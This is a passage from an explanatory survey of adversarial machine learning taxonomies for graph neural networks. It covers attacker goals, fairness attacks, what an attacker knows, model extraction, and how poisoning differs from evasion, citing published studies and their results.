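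The conventions differ on the first and last rows, so success rates for "targeted attacks" in an image paper and a graph paper may describe attacks with different goals.

### Integrity, availability and privacy

The terms for the three security violations have also changed in meaning. In 2011, Huang and colleagues still tied integrity to false negatives, and they described an availability attack as one that causes so many false negatives and false positives that the system becomes effectively unusable.

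Two attacks on Polygraph, a program that learns to recognise computer worms from features of their network traffic, illustrate the difference between integrity and availability. In the integrity attack, the attacker adds irrelevant features to worm traffic so that Polygraph includes them in its signature for the worm. The attacker then drops those features, and the worm no longer matches. In the availability attack, the attacker adds features that also occur in innocent traffic, so that Polygraph starts to block legitimate users.

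Vassilev and colleagues define the terms more broadly:

- An integrity violation forces a system to perform badly against its intended objectives and to produce predictions that suit the adversary.
- An availability breakdown disrupts other users' timely and reliable access to the system.
- A privacy compromise leaks restricted or proprietary information, which can concern the training data or the model's own parameters and architecture.

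For generative models they add misuse as a further goal.

This definition of integrity is broad enough to cover almost any successful attack on a model's predictions, including the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, since that attacker wanted to block legitimate mail. It therefore doesn't separate integrity attacks from availability attacks. For poisoning, the difference is mostly how many samples are affected. Vassilev and colleagues write that availability poisoning typically degrades a model on all samples, while targeted and backdoor poisoning cause integrity violations on a small set of samples.

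This moves some attacks from one heading to the other. Huang and colleagues called the focused attack, which blocks one particular legitimate email, a targeted availability attack. The NIST taxonomy classes it as targeted poisoning, which is an integrity violation. There is also a move in the opposite direction, from integrity to availability. Under availability poisoning, the taxonomy includes an attack on detectors that protect industrial control systems. The attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while the detector is retraining, so that real attacks later go unnoticed. Huang and colleagues classed their own attack on a traffic detector as an integrity attack, though it also made the detector miss real attacks.

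An attack that lowers a GNN's accuracy across a whole graph is even harder to classify. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) presents a poisoning attack with this goal. Under the 2011 definition, it is an availability attack if the model becomes unusable. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% would presumably count, but a fall to 70% might not. In that case, the attack would be neither an availability attack nor, if the graph has no harmful classes, an integrity attack.

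Biggio and Roli call any poisoning attack that aims to maximise test error an availability attack, so they don't need to say how far accuracy must fall. Vassilev and colleagues also put indiscriminate poisoning under availability, but both frameworks treat evasion as an integrity violation. Suppose an attacker adds 200 edges to Cora, and accuracy falls by ten points whether the operator trained the model before or after the change. Under both frameworks, the attacker's goal is integrity in the first case and availability in the second, even though the attacker wants the same result. The two categories differ here only in when the model was trained, which the frameworks already cover under another heading.

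The NIST index of attack classes lists evasion only under integrity, but the NIST definitions don't require this. Vassilev and colleagues allow for availability attacks at deployment time, and a classifier that is wrong about most nodes arguably does not give its users reliable access to anything. For whole-graph attacks, it seems clearer to state the set of victims and the objective than to use the label "integrity" or "availability".

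### Goals that graphs add

So far, the attacker has wanted the model to misclassify nodes. Attackers may also want to change or learn something about edges, groups of nodes or whole graphs.

The simplest of these goals to define is making a model mislabel a whole graph, such as classifying a toxic molecule as safe. The attacker can use Biggio and Roli's formula with the graph in place of $x$. Each molecule is a separate input with its own budget, so there is no shared adjacency matrix to complicate the problem. Zügner and Günnemann mention 2018 evasion attacks on this task.

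An attacker may instead want to hide a link. Two people who secretly work together may not want a link prediction model to suggest a connection between them. Suppose the model counts the contacts each pair has in common and flags pairs with at least 3. If the two share four contacts, they have to cut at least two ties, each to a different shared contact, to bring the count down to 2. This is an integrity attack even by the 2011 definition, because the model misses a link it should have found. An attack on link prediction can also be indiscriminate, meant to worsen the model's predictions in general. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) describes a poisoning attack in which the attacker looks for the links that most affect the model's training.

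Hiding a community is a similar goal for a larger group. A community is a set of nodes with many links among themselves, and a ring of fraudulent accounts may show up as one. The attacker wants the detection algorithm to scatter the ring's members among other communities. Community detection normally has no labelled examples, so the attacker can't measure success by a loss on the true class. One alternative is to measure the largest share of the ring that ends up in any single community. If that falls from ten accounts out of ten to three out of ten, an investigator who finds one account will find at most two others in the same community. Biggio and Roli restrict their framework to supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and refer readers to separate threat models for clustering.

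Some attackers want to learn about private links rather than cause wrong predictions. The operator of a social network might let outsiders query a GNN while keeping the list of contacts secret. In the one-layer GNN described earlier, the representation of node $v$ depends only on its own features and those of its neighbours. An attacker who can change the features of node $u$ can therefore test for a link by querying the model before and after the change. If the scores at $v$ change, $u$ and $v$ must be neighbours. With two layers, the scores at $v$ may also change if $u$ is only a neighbour's neighbour, so the attacker has to judge from the size of the change and will sometimes be wrong.

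Link inference is a privacy attack, but its class within the NIST taxonomy depends on what counts as a record. It is membership inference if each edge is a record, but closer to attribute inference if each record is a person whose attributes include their contacts. Vassilev and colleagues mention attribute inference in their text but give it no number of its own in the index for predictive AI.

### Making a model unfair

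Some attacks on graphs aim to make a model treat groups of people differently while its accuracy stays nearly the same. Researchers usually measure the difference with statistical parity, also called demographic parity. For a model with two classes and two groups, the gap is

$$\Delta_{SP} = \big| P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid s = 0) - P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid s = 1) \big|$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class and $s$ is the person's group. A second measure, equal opportunity, compares how often the model is right about members of each group who have the same true class.

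An attack can make a model less fair without making it less accurate, because accuracy doesn't depend on who the mistakes affect. Suppose a model selects people for a job interview from two groups of 100, each with 50 qualified candidates. At first it wrongly selects five people and wrongly rejects five in each group, so it selects 50 from each and is right 90% of the time. After an attack, its only mistakes are wrongly selecting ten people in the first group and wrongly rejecting ten in the second. It is still right 90% of the time, but it now selects 60 people from the first group and 40 from the second, a gap of 20 percentage points in selection rates.

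Hussain, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Inter-Group Link Injection Degrades the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, were the first to attack a GNN's fairness, by adding links between groups. Zhang and colleagues then wrote the goal as an optimisation problem in which the attacker maximises the gap in predictions while changing at most $\Delta$ edges and keeping the change in the model's ordinary loss on the training nodes within $\epsilon$. The limit on the loss is meant to conceal the attack, since an operator who sees accuracy fall may suspect tampering and discard the data.

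The attack had mixed results. In an evasion experiment on a Facebook network, changing up to 5% of the edges raised the fairness gap for EDITS, a method designed to make GNNs fairer, from 0.27 to 5.55 points. Accuracy fell only from 79.30% to 78.24%. But random edge changes raised the gap to 4.65 points, so most of the increase may reflect the fragility of EDITS more than the strength of the attack. On data from Pokec, a Slovak social network, the attack made an ordinary GCN fairer, reducing the gap from 7.13 to 5.08 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker results on the GCN to their surrogate, which, unlike the GCN, was trained for fairness.

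Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your Models Still Fair?*, obtained a larger effect with fake accounts. They used a sample of Pokec with 67,796 users, 10,262 of them labelled, and trained models to predict a user's field of work. The two groups were users from different regions. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate GNN and runs it repeatedly with random parts switched off. Users whose predictions vary most are probably the easiest to influence, so the attacker selects them as contacts for the fake accounts.
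2. The attacker assigns half of the fake accounts to each region and connects each one only to selected users from that region. Information then spreads more within each region than between them.
3. The attacker adjusts the fake accounts' features to widen the difference in the surrogate's outputs between regions, with a term in the objective that keeps the predictions accurate.

The number of fake accounts was 1% of the number of labelled users, or about 100 accounts in the whole network. Luo and colleagues then trained the victim models on the altered graph and averaged the results over five runs. They also ran attacks designed to reduce accuracy, with the same number of fake accounts. The results for a GCN were:

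| Attack on the GCN | Accuracy | Parity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.22% | 7.13 |
| Luo and colleagues' fairness attack | 70.50% | 17.36 |
| TDGIA, an accuracy attack | 62.20% | 1.66 |
| G2A2C, an accuracy attack | 39.41% | 6.89 |

G2A2C ruined the model's accuracy but left the gap almost unchanged, and TDGIA narrowed it. An attacker who wants unfair predictions therefore can't rely on an ordinary accuracy attack. The fairness attack worked less well on GraphSAGE, another common GNN, where the gap rose only from 4.29 to 6.20 points. It did work on models designed to be fair, such as FairSIN, where the gap rose from 1.73 to 9.48 points.

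Figge, Gunneweg and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Fairness*, repeated the study and confirmed that the attack makes standard GNNs less fair while largely preserving their accuracy. They could only partly confirm that it outperforms other attacks, because they had trouble reproducing those attacks.

Fairness attacks do not fit easily into the three security violations. They aren't privacy attacks, since the attacker learns nothing from the model. The term "availability attack" also describes them poorly, because the service still runs and is about as accurate as before. But Luo and colleagues suggest a motive that resembles sabotage, in which an attacker makes a shop's recommendations worse for one group of customers so that those customers leave.

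An attack on fairness best fits NIST's category of integrity, but the fit depends on the system's "intended objectives". FairSIN is designed to be fair, so an attack that makes it unfair violates its integrity. An ordinary GCN is trained only for accuracy, so it is less clear that the same attack violates an objective unless the operator has stated fairness as one. The 2011 definitions instead classify the attack by the errors it causes. If it makes a fraud detector flag more honest people in one region and miss more fraud in another, the first change violates availability and the second violates integrity.

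The NIST class closest to a fairness attack is subpopulation poisoning, a form of targeted poisoning in which the attacker causes errors throughout a group that shares certain features. But a fairness attacker doesn't necessarily want more errors in either group. In the job interview example, each group has ten mistakes both before and after the attack.

The older game between attacker and defender fits this goal better than the named categories do, because its cost function $C$ may depend on the input, which can include the person's group. In the same example, suppose each selected person adds 1/100 to the total if they belong to the first group and subtracts 1/100 if they belong to the second. The total after the attack is (60 − 40)/100 = 0.20, which equals the parity gap. An attacker who doesn't care which group benefits can try both signs and keep the larger result.

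An attacker can also target a definition of fairness that doesn't involve groups. *Deceptive Fairness Attacks on Graphs via Meta Learning* (Kang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) covers attacks on individual fairness as well, the principle that a model should treat similar people similarly. Fairness attacks aren't confined to graphs. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes a poisoning method that makes ordinary classifiers less fair while maintaining their overall performance.

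Vassilev and colleagues note that operators can usually detect availability poisoning by monitoring standard measures such as accuracy. This monitoring can miss an attack on fairness. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the GCN's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point while the parity gap more than doubled. Luo and colleagues recommend monitoring fairness as well, but the operator must first choose which groups to compare and which definition of fairness to use.

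## What the attacker knows

Zhang and colleagues attributed their fairness attack's weaker results on the GCN to a poorly matched surrogate model. An attacker who knew more about the victim model could have built a surrogate that matched it more closely. Researchers call an attack white-box, gray-box or black-box depending on whether the attacker has full, partial or minimal knowledge, but they define these categories differently.

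### The four components of knowledge

Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as a tuple:

$$\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\mathcal{X}$ the set of features, $f$ the learning algorithm and the loss it minimises, and $w$ the trained parameters. For the spam filter SpamBayes, $\mathcal{D}$ is the user's labelled mail, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of tokens, $f$ is the public source code and $w$ is the list of token scores. Together, these four components make up the $\theta$ in Biggio and Roli's formula for the best attack.

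A hat marks a component that the attacker has to estimate or replace. The main cases are:

- Perfect knowledge, or white-box: $(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$. The attacker knows everything about the victim.
- Limited knowledge with surrogate data: $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, f, \hat{w})$. The attacker knows the features and the kind of algorithm, collects similar data and trains a surrogate on it. Queries to the victim may supply the labels.
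- Limited knowledge with a surrogate learner: $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$. The attacker also has to guess the kind of algorithm.
- "Zero" knowledge, or black-box: $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \hat{\mathcal{X}}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$. The attacker has to estimate all four.

Biggio and Roli call both limited-knowledge cases gray-box. The parameters $w$ have a hat in every case except perfect knowledge because they depend on the other three components. An attacker who has the exact data, features and algorithm can usually repeat the training and get nearly the same $w$. A secret random starting point could prevent this if different starting points led to substantially different classifiers, but Huang and colleagues knew of no strong guarantee that it would.

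The surrogate-learner case also includes attackers who know the victim's algorithm but use a simpler model because the original is too hard to optimise against. How this scheme classifies an attack can therefore depend on how the attacker computes it as well as on what the attacker knows.

Biggio and Roli argue that nobody attacks a classifier with zero knowledge. The attacker at least knows what the classifier is for and which changes could affect its features. For example, adding code that never executes has no effect on a malware detector that runs each program and watches what it does, so an attacker who doesn't know whether the detector runs programs or only reads them may waste every attempt. The attacker also has some idea of the training data, since a model that tells animals apart must have learned from pictures of animals. The black-box tuple therefore includes all four components,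 each with a hat to mark it as an estimate.

An attack built on a surrogate is useful only if it transfers, meaning it also works on the victim model. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies the victim's vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity as the two main influences on transfer. The attacker chooses the surrogate, so an attacker who knows little about a vulnerable victim may still succeed.

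### Features the attacker can read and features the attacker can write

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, pointed out that earlier studies used "black-box" to mean different things. In one, the attacker knew the victim's full feature representation, while in another the attacker had only the raw data. They also described a commercial malware detector that fits none of the usual labels. Its architecture is public, but its training data are private. Anyone can work out some of its features, such as a program's system calls, but the company keeps others secret, such as reputation scores.

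Their FAIL model describes an attacker along four dimensions:

- Features: the features that the attacker can read
- Algorithm: the learning algorithm that the attacker uses to prepare the attack, which may differ from the victim's
- Instances: the labelled training examples available to the attacker
- Leverage: the features that the attacker can change

The first three roughly match $\mathcal{X}$, $f$ and $\mathcal{D}$, with the parameters counted as part of the algorithm. Leverage is a capability rather than a kind of knowledge, but Suciu and colleagues include it because an attacker may be able to read a feature but not change it. One of their examples is a system that uses tweets and public vulnerability databases to predict which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit. The attacker can read all of this data and post misleading tweets, but can't edit the databases or stop other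 people from tweeting.

An attacker may also be able to change a feature indirectly without being able to see it. For example, a malware author who can't see a program's reputation score might still raise it by getting many people to install the program. Features the attacker can't see make the surrogate a poor copy of the victim, while features the attacker can't change may cancel out the effect of changes to the others.

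Suciu and colleagues tested JSMA, an evasion attack, on a network that classifies handwritten digits. JSMA changes the pairs of pixels that do most to make the network predict the attacker's chosen digit. The researchers ran 11 experiments of 100 attacks each, limiting the attacker along one dimension at a time.

They also designed a poisoning attack called StingRay and tried it on Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps with 545,333 features. To get a malicious app past the detector, the attacker takes a harmless app that resembles it, adds a few of the malicious app's features and submits the result for training. The altered app still passes for harmless, so it gets the label "benign" without any help from the attacker. The attacker makes more of these apps until the surrogate accepts the malicious one, up to a limit of 425, or 0.5% of the training set. They used a version of StingRay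 for images against a network that classifies photographs.

The table gives the percentage of attacks that would succeed against the victim if the attacker launched all of them.

| What the attacker lacks | Evasion, digits | Poisoning, Android apps | Poisoning, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 50% | 74% |
| Knowledge of some features | 3–7% | 5–13% | 67–74% |
| Knowledge of the exact algorithm | 10–20% | 42–48% | 68–72% |
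| Some or all of the training data | 18–19% | 24–39% | 68–76% |
| Control of some features | 4–80% | 32% | 72–79% |

Hiding features from the attacker did the most to protect the app detector and was among the best protections for the digit reader. The attacker might not realize in advance that the attacks will fail, because the success rate on a surrogate can greatly overstate the success rate on the victim. In the digit experiments with hidden features, where the attacker saw each picture with its border cropped off, 67% to 86% of the attacks fooled the surrogate but only 3% to 7% would have fooled the victim.

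The algorithm also mattered for evasion, which contradicts an earlier study that found architecture unimportant. Suciu and colleagues suggest that the earlier study's method of generating training data made its surrogate an unusually close copy of the victim model.

Limiting the attacker's knowledge clearly didn't do much to protect the photograph classifier. The attacker did slightly better with 35,000 training images than with the full set, and better still when it could change only part of each image. Suciu and colleagues think smaller changes made the poisoned images less conspicuous. The test used only 100 target images, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

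### What the attacker can ask

An attacker can make up for missing knowledge by querying the victim. Suciu and colleagues treat the number of queries as a budget constraint, separate from their four dimensions. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) make queries central to their taxonomy of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers.

They first ask whether the attacker can query the victim at all before sending the final input. Someone who writes malware to infect a particular company may have no way to test it on that company's detector. At the other extreme, an attacker may own the hardware that runs an encrypted model, and can then send unlimited queries without being able to read the parameters. For attackers who can query, the taxonomy distinguishes three kinds of answer:

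- hard-label, which is only the predicted class
- top-k, which gives confidence scores for the few most likely classes
- the complete confidence vector, which has a score for every class

The taxonomy also covers the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data. Quality is how much this data overlaps with the victim's training data, which can be not at all, partially or completely. Overlap refers to the kinds of images and labels, so complete overlap doesn't require the same individual images. Quantity is whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model. An attacker who downloads a ready-made model may need no data, but still benefits from the data that model was trained on. Suya and colleagues therefore classify such attacks by the overlap between the downloaded model's training data and the victim's.

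Three levels of data quality, two of data quantity and four of access (no queries, or queries that return one of the three kinds of answer) give 24 combinations. Suya and colleagues found no published attacks for 12 of them, including every combination in which the attacker has plenty of data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the victim's. They consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, because anyone can collect many loosely similar images from the internet but few people can sample from a company's private data.

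Researchers found only one attack designed for top-k answers, though many commercial services give such answers. To see whether the gap was easy to fill, they adapted a strong attack that normally needs the complete vector of class scores. The adapted attack received only the top class's score and had up to 100,000 queries to make the model predict a chosen wrong class. It clearly beat the existing top-k attack but mostly lost to SignFlip, which uses only the predicted class.

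Confidence scores may still be useful to an attacker. An attacker who receives them can always ignore them and run SignFlip, so the best possible top-k attack is at least as good as SignFlip. Published attacks are not the best possible ones, so a ranking of attackers by how much they know may not match the ranking of the attacks that researchers have built for them.

### What there is to know about a graph

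On a graph, the training data $\mathcal{D}$ has parts that an attacker can know separately. In Cora, these are the adjacency matrix $A$, the feature matrix $X$ and the 140 labels. (The feature set $\mathcal{X}$ is only the list of 1,433 words that $X$ records.) On a social network, friendships may be public while profiles are private. Labels can be harder to get than either, and Jin and colleagues note that an attacker can't always obtain those needed to train a surrogate.

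Knowing the victim's parameters is also less useful when the input is a graph. An attacker who has all the parameters of an image classifier can compute its prediction for any picture. For a two-layer GNN, the attacker also needs the features and edges of the target's neighbours and of their neighbours. If a paper has three neighbours and the attacker can't see the features of one of them, the attacker is missing one of the four feature vectors that the first layer averages for that paper.

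In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) ranked attackers on graphs by their access to the model and tested an attack for each level. Each attack deleted one edge within two steps of the target node. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN on Cora before and after each attack.

| Level of access | What the attacker can use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | All information, including gradients | 81.0% | 71.3% |
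| Practical black-box, with confidence | Predictions and their confidence | 81.0% | 71.2% |
| Practical black-box, labels only | Predicted classes | 81.0% | 71.2% |
| Restricted black-box | Queries on some nodes, but not on those under attack | 80.2% | 75.0% |

The three attackers who could query the model about the target did equally well. An exhaustive search over all permitted deletions reduced accuracy to 70.7%, so extra knowledge could hardly have improved their attacks. The restricted attacker, tested on a separate set of nodes, had to learn a general strategy from some nodes and apply it to others. It caused about half as much damage, though random deletions reduced accuracy on the same nodes by less than two points.

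In a second experiment, the gradient-based white-box attack was much less effective than the others. The victim model had to count the connected components of a small graph. In one setting with graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, the white-box attack reduced accuracy only from 98.9% to 95.8%, while the attack that used only predicted classes reduced it to 70.2%. Dai and colleagues suggest that the model's pooling step spreads the gradient so evenly that most edges look alike to the attacker.

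### Seven ways to copy a graph neural network

Model extraction depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the graph, because the attacker needs something to train the copy on. *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) considers three kinds of knowledge: the features of some nodes, the edges, and a "shadow" graph from the same domain, such as another community in the same social network. An attacker may have or lack each kind, which gives eight combinations. The paper leaves the case where the attacker has none of the three as an open problem and numbers the other seven from 0 to 6.

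In Attack-0, for example, someone opens several accounts in a credit network and can see their profiles and transactions. In Attack-1, a security flaw reveals some profiles but no transactions. In Attack-2, the attacker collects a public list of friendships, but all the profiles are private.

The attacker has to fill in whatever is missing. In Attack-0, the attacker estimates the features of unseen neighbours from known nodes nearby, assuming that linked nodes are similar. In Attack-1, the attacker uses an algorithm to generate plausible edges from the features. In Attack-2, the attacker gives each node a unique identifier in place of its features.

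Wu and colleagues measured how often the copy made the same prediction as the victim on Cora and on Citeseer, another citation network:

| Attack | Node features | Edges | Shadow graph | Agreement, Cora | Agreement, Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Some nodes | Around those nodes | No | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| 1 | Some nodes | No | No | 82.5% | 75.4% |
| 2 | No | Whole graph | No | 80.9% | 60.2% |
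| 3 | No | No | Yes | 79.0% | 71.4% |
| 4 | Some nodes | Around those nodes | Yes | 79.0% | 73.6% |
| 5 | Some nodes | No | Yes | 80.7% | 72.7% |
| 6 | No | Whole graph | Yes | 79.1% | 73.1% |

Attacks 0 to 2 and Attacks 3 to 6 faced different victim models, which limits comparisons between the two groups. Attack-4's copy agrees with the victim less often than Attack-0's, even though Attack-4 has the same information plus a shadow graph, but this doesn't show that a shadow graph does harm. Within the first group, the attacker with both features and edges did best. Edges alone helped little on Citeseer, where Attack-2 did worse than a simple neural network that served as a baseline and agreed with the victim 63.2% of the time.

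In Attack-3, the attacker trains the copy entirely on the shadow graph and its labels, without using the victim's answers. Both models are about 81% accurate on Cora, so much of their 79.0% agreement probably comes from both being right. This attacker may be better described as building a competing model than as stealing one.

### What "black-box" means for graphs

Wu and colleagues call all seven attackers black-box because none of them knows the victim model's parameters or sees its confidence scores. Other graph researchers use the term differently.

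In *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2022), the attacker can't see the model's parameters but can query it repeatedly and see a score for every class. The attacker knows the target node's neighbours, which Wang and colleagues consider reasonable because the attacker controls the target and people know their own contacts. The attacker also needs the target's true class to calculate the loss after each query.

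In *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020), the black-box attacker can reach only some of the nodes and attack only a few of those. The attacker chooses them with an importance score similar to PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by their links. The attacker calculates this score from the graph's structure, without querying the model. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021) describes the setup as "not completely black-box", though it acknowledges that the setup uses very little information about the model.

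In their 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one without the model's parameters or the labels. They don't mention queries in this definition. Jin and colleagues give the black-box attacker the model's output and the entire adjacency and feature matrices, which is far more than someone with one social network account could see.

The meaning of "gray-box" is no more consistent. Ngo and colleagues use it for an attacker who has the training data and labels and trains a surrogate model, while Wang and colleagues use it for one who knows part of the model's internal parameters and structure.

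These attackers can't all be ranked by how much they know, because two of them each have information the other lacks. Wang and colleagues' attacker gets detailed answers from the model but may know only one node's neighbours. Ma and colleagues' attacker knows more about the network and less about the model. If one attack succeeds more often, the reader can't tell from the label "black-box" whether it used a better method or had better information.

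### What extra knowledge is worth

Researchers can measure how much knowledge helps an attacker by changing only what the attacker knows and keeping the goal and budget fixed. Huang and colleagues did this with their attack on the backbone traffic detector. The detector learns the main patterns of normal variation in traffic and flags traffic that doesn't fit them. If the attacker adds junk traffic along one route during training, the detector learns to treat large swings on that route as normal, including the swing caused by a later flood.

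They compared three attackers:

- An uninformed attacker knows nothing about the traffic and adds junk at random.
- A locally informed attacker sees the current volume on the link where the junk enters the network.
- A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic.

Seeing the current volume helps an attacker who wants to raise the variance of the traffic. Suppose a route carries 10 units in a quiet hour and 20 in a busy one, so the variance is 25, and the attacker has 10 units of junk traffic to add. Adding all of it in the busy hour makes the volumes 10 and 30 and raises the variance to 100, while adding it in the quiet hour makes both volumes 20 and reduces the variance to zero. An attacker who can see the traffic will choose the busy hour, while one who picks an hour at random gets an average variance of 50.

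The locally informed attacker caused the rise in missed floods from 3.67% to 28%. Huang and colleagues plotted the other two attackers' results as curves. They acknowledged that nobody could have the globally informed attacker's knowledge, and included this case to find the limits of the method. The locally informed attacker is more realistic, since anyone who has taken over the entry point to a network could measure the traffic there.

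### Whether to test against an attacker who knows everything

Many researchers test defenses against a white-box attacker even when no such attacker is likely to exist. They usually justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that Huang and colleagues interpret to mean that security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. A system that is safe only while its design stays secret can become unsafe after a single leak.

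Huang and colleagues apply the principle differently to each component of knowledge. They advise designers to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, as cryptographers do with encryption algorithms. Features are easier to hide, but many are standard for their task, and an attacker may be able to approximate the rest. They think it is more reasonable to assume secret training data, because organisations often have separate reasons to protect users' data. Even then, a spammer can get some messages into the training set by sending them.

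Biggio and Roli also justify white-box tests on the grounds that they measure the worst case. The damage a fully informed attacker can do is an upper bound on the damage from anyone who knows less. This argument works only if the test uses the best available attack. In Dai and colleagues' graph classification experiment, a defender who ran only the gradient attack would have estimated the worst-case accuracy at 95.8%, but an attacker who saw only the predicted classes could reduce it to 70.2%. A white-box test should therefore include the attacks designed for less informed attackers.

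The main objection to white-box tests is that they exaggerate the threat. Huang and colleagues warn that a threat model can be too pessimistic if it gives the attacker an unrealistic amount of information. Suciu and colleagues argue that most security-critical systems use proprietary models, so white-box access may not reflect what real attackers can do. Ngo and colleagues call the assumption of white-box access "strong but often unrealistic".

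The results of Suciu and colleagues support this objection for some systems but not others. Hiding some features cut the success rate of their evasion attack from 80% to 7% or less, so the white-box figure would be a poor estimate of the danger from an outsider. On photographs, hiding features reduced the success rate of poisoning by at most seven percentage points. It would be hard to know in advance which case applies to a new system.

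A model's details may also not stay secret. An attacker who can query a model may be able to copy much of its behaviour, as Wu and colleagues did with GNNs, and then run white-box attacks on the copy. Their best copy disagreed with the original on about one node in ten, and attacks that work on a copy don't always work on the original, so extraction doesn't give the attacker perfect knowledge.

White-box tests seem better at showing that a system is safe than that it is in danger. A classifier that withstands the strongest known white-box attacks will probably withstand the same attackers when they know less, but one that fails may still be safe from the people who actually want to attack it. For a system like Drebin, it would make sense to report both the fully informed attacker's 50% success rate and the 5% to 13% rate of the attacker who can't see all the features, and to note that the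 lower rate applies only while those features stay secret.

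## When the attacker acts: before or after training

An attacker who can't see a model's features or parameters may still be able to influence how the model learns them. The Berkeley researchers' influence axis separates these causative attacks, such as poisoning, from exploratory attacks, such as evasion.

In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks by whether the attacker acts during training or after deployment. The damage can come later than the attack. For example, a spam filter poisoned during training does no harm until it starts sorting mail.

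Privacy attacks usually happen after deployment, but they can also begin during training. Huang and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that someone who contributes some of the training records might be able to manipulate a system into revealing information about the other records. Privacy attacks during training are one of the two combinations that Biggio and Roli left empty in their table.

### One optimisation problem or two

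In an evasion attack on a graph, the victim has already trained the model on the clean graph $G = (A, X)$ and obtained the parameters $\theta^*$. The attacker looks for the altered graph $G'$ that does the most damage at the nodes in a set $T$:

$$\max_{G' \in \Phi(G)} \; \sum_{u \in T} \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(G')_u,\, y_u\big)$$

As before, $\Phi(G)$ is the set of graphs the attacker is able and allowed to produce, and $\ell$ is the loss at node $u$. The parameters are fixed, so the attacker can evaluate a candidate graph by running the model once.

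In a poisoning attack, the victim trains on the altered graph, so the parameters depend on what the attacker did:

$$\max_{G' \in \Phi(G)} \; \sum_{u \in T} \ell\big(f_{\theta^*(G')}(G')_u,\, y_u\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(G') = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(\theta, G')$$

This is a two-level, or bilevel, problem because the attacker has to solve the victim's training problem for each candidate graph before evaluating that graph.

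A detector with a single parameter illustrates the difference. It gives each file a suspicion score and sets its threshold halfway between the average scores of the harmless and harmful training files. If the harmless files score 1, 2 and 3 and the harmful ones 7, 8 and 9, the threshold is 5. An attacker with a harmful file that scores 6 can evade the trained detector by altering the file until it scores below 5. Alternatively, the attacker can poison the detector before training by adding four files that score 6 to the harmless training set. This raises the harmless average from 2 to 4.3 and the threshold to 6.1, so the detector accepts the harmful file unaltered.

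Because of the second level, poisoning takes much more computation than evasion. If running a trained model takes a hundredth of a second and training one takes a second, testing each of the 3.66 million possible new edges in Cora would take about ten hours for evasion and six weeks for poisoning. Attackers can avoid most of this work by estimating the effect of retraining, as Zügner and Günnemann did with meta-gradients.

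### One edge with two effects

When an attacker poisons an image classifier, the altered pictures affect later predictions only through the learned parameters. The classifier may then mislabel a picture that the attacker never touched. In the poisoning formula for graphs, $G'$ appears both in the training problem and as the input to the trained model. In the transductive setting, the model trains and predicts on the same graph, so one false edge can change both the learned parameters and the input at prediction time.

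Suppose an attacker adds an edge between an unlabelled theory paper and a labelled paper on neural networks. The theory paper now has a neighbour on a different topic, which could mislead even a model trained before the attack. The edge also changes the labelled paper's averaged features and therefore its loss, so a model trained after the attack will learn different weights.

Many edges have only the first effect. In a two-layer model that averages over neighbours, an added edge changes a labelled paper's output only if it touches that paper or one of its neighbours. If Cora's 140 labelled papers have the average 3.9 neighbours each, they and their neighbours make up at most about 690 of the 2,708 papers. More than half of all possible pairs of papers include no paper from this group. Adding an edge between such a pair doesn't change the training loss, so the model learns the same weights,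 apart from any randomness in training. Adding the edge before training counts as poisoning by the usual definition, but it can affect predictions only in the way an evasion attack does.

The overlap also makes published classifications inconsistent. The survey by Jin and colleagues lists Nettack as both evasion and poisoning, while *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) lists it only as poisoning.

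### Whether only backdoors need both kinds of control

Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. In a transductive graph, anyone who can add an edge to a test node before training has both kinds of control, whether or not they want a backdoor.

The statement may still hold for graphs if "require" means that the attack would fail without control of both training and test data. An attacker could mislead a model by changing only edges near labelled papers, and nothing close to the target, or by changing only the target's edges after training. A backdoor needs the trigger both during and after training. But on a transductive graph, an attacker's control of both kinds of data doesn't help to identify the attack as a backdoor.

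The integrity attack on the worm detector Polygraph is a better counterexample. The attacker has to control the worm's traffic during training, to add the irrelevant features, and afterwards, to drop them, yet the attack has no trigger. The worm gets through when the planted features are absent, which is almost the reverse of a backdoor. Backdoors also don't always require control of the training data. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker who controls the source code can plant one.

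### Remembering the clean graph

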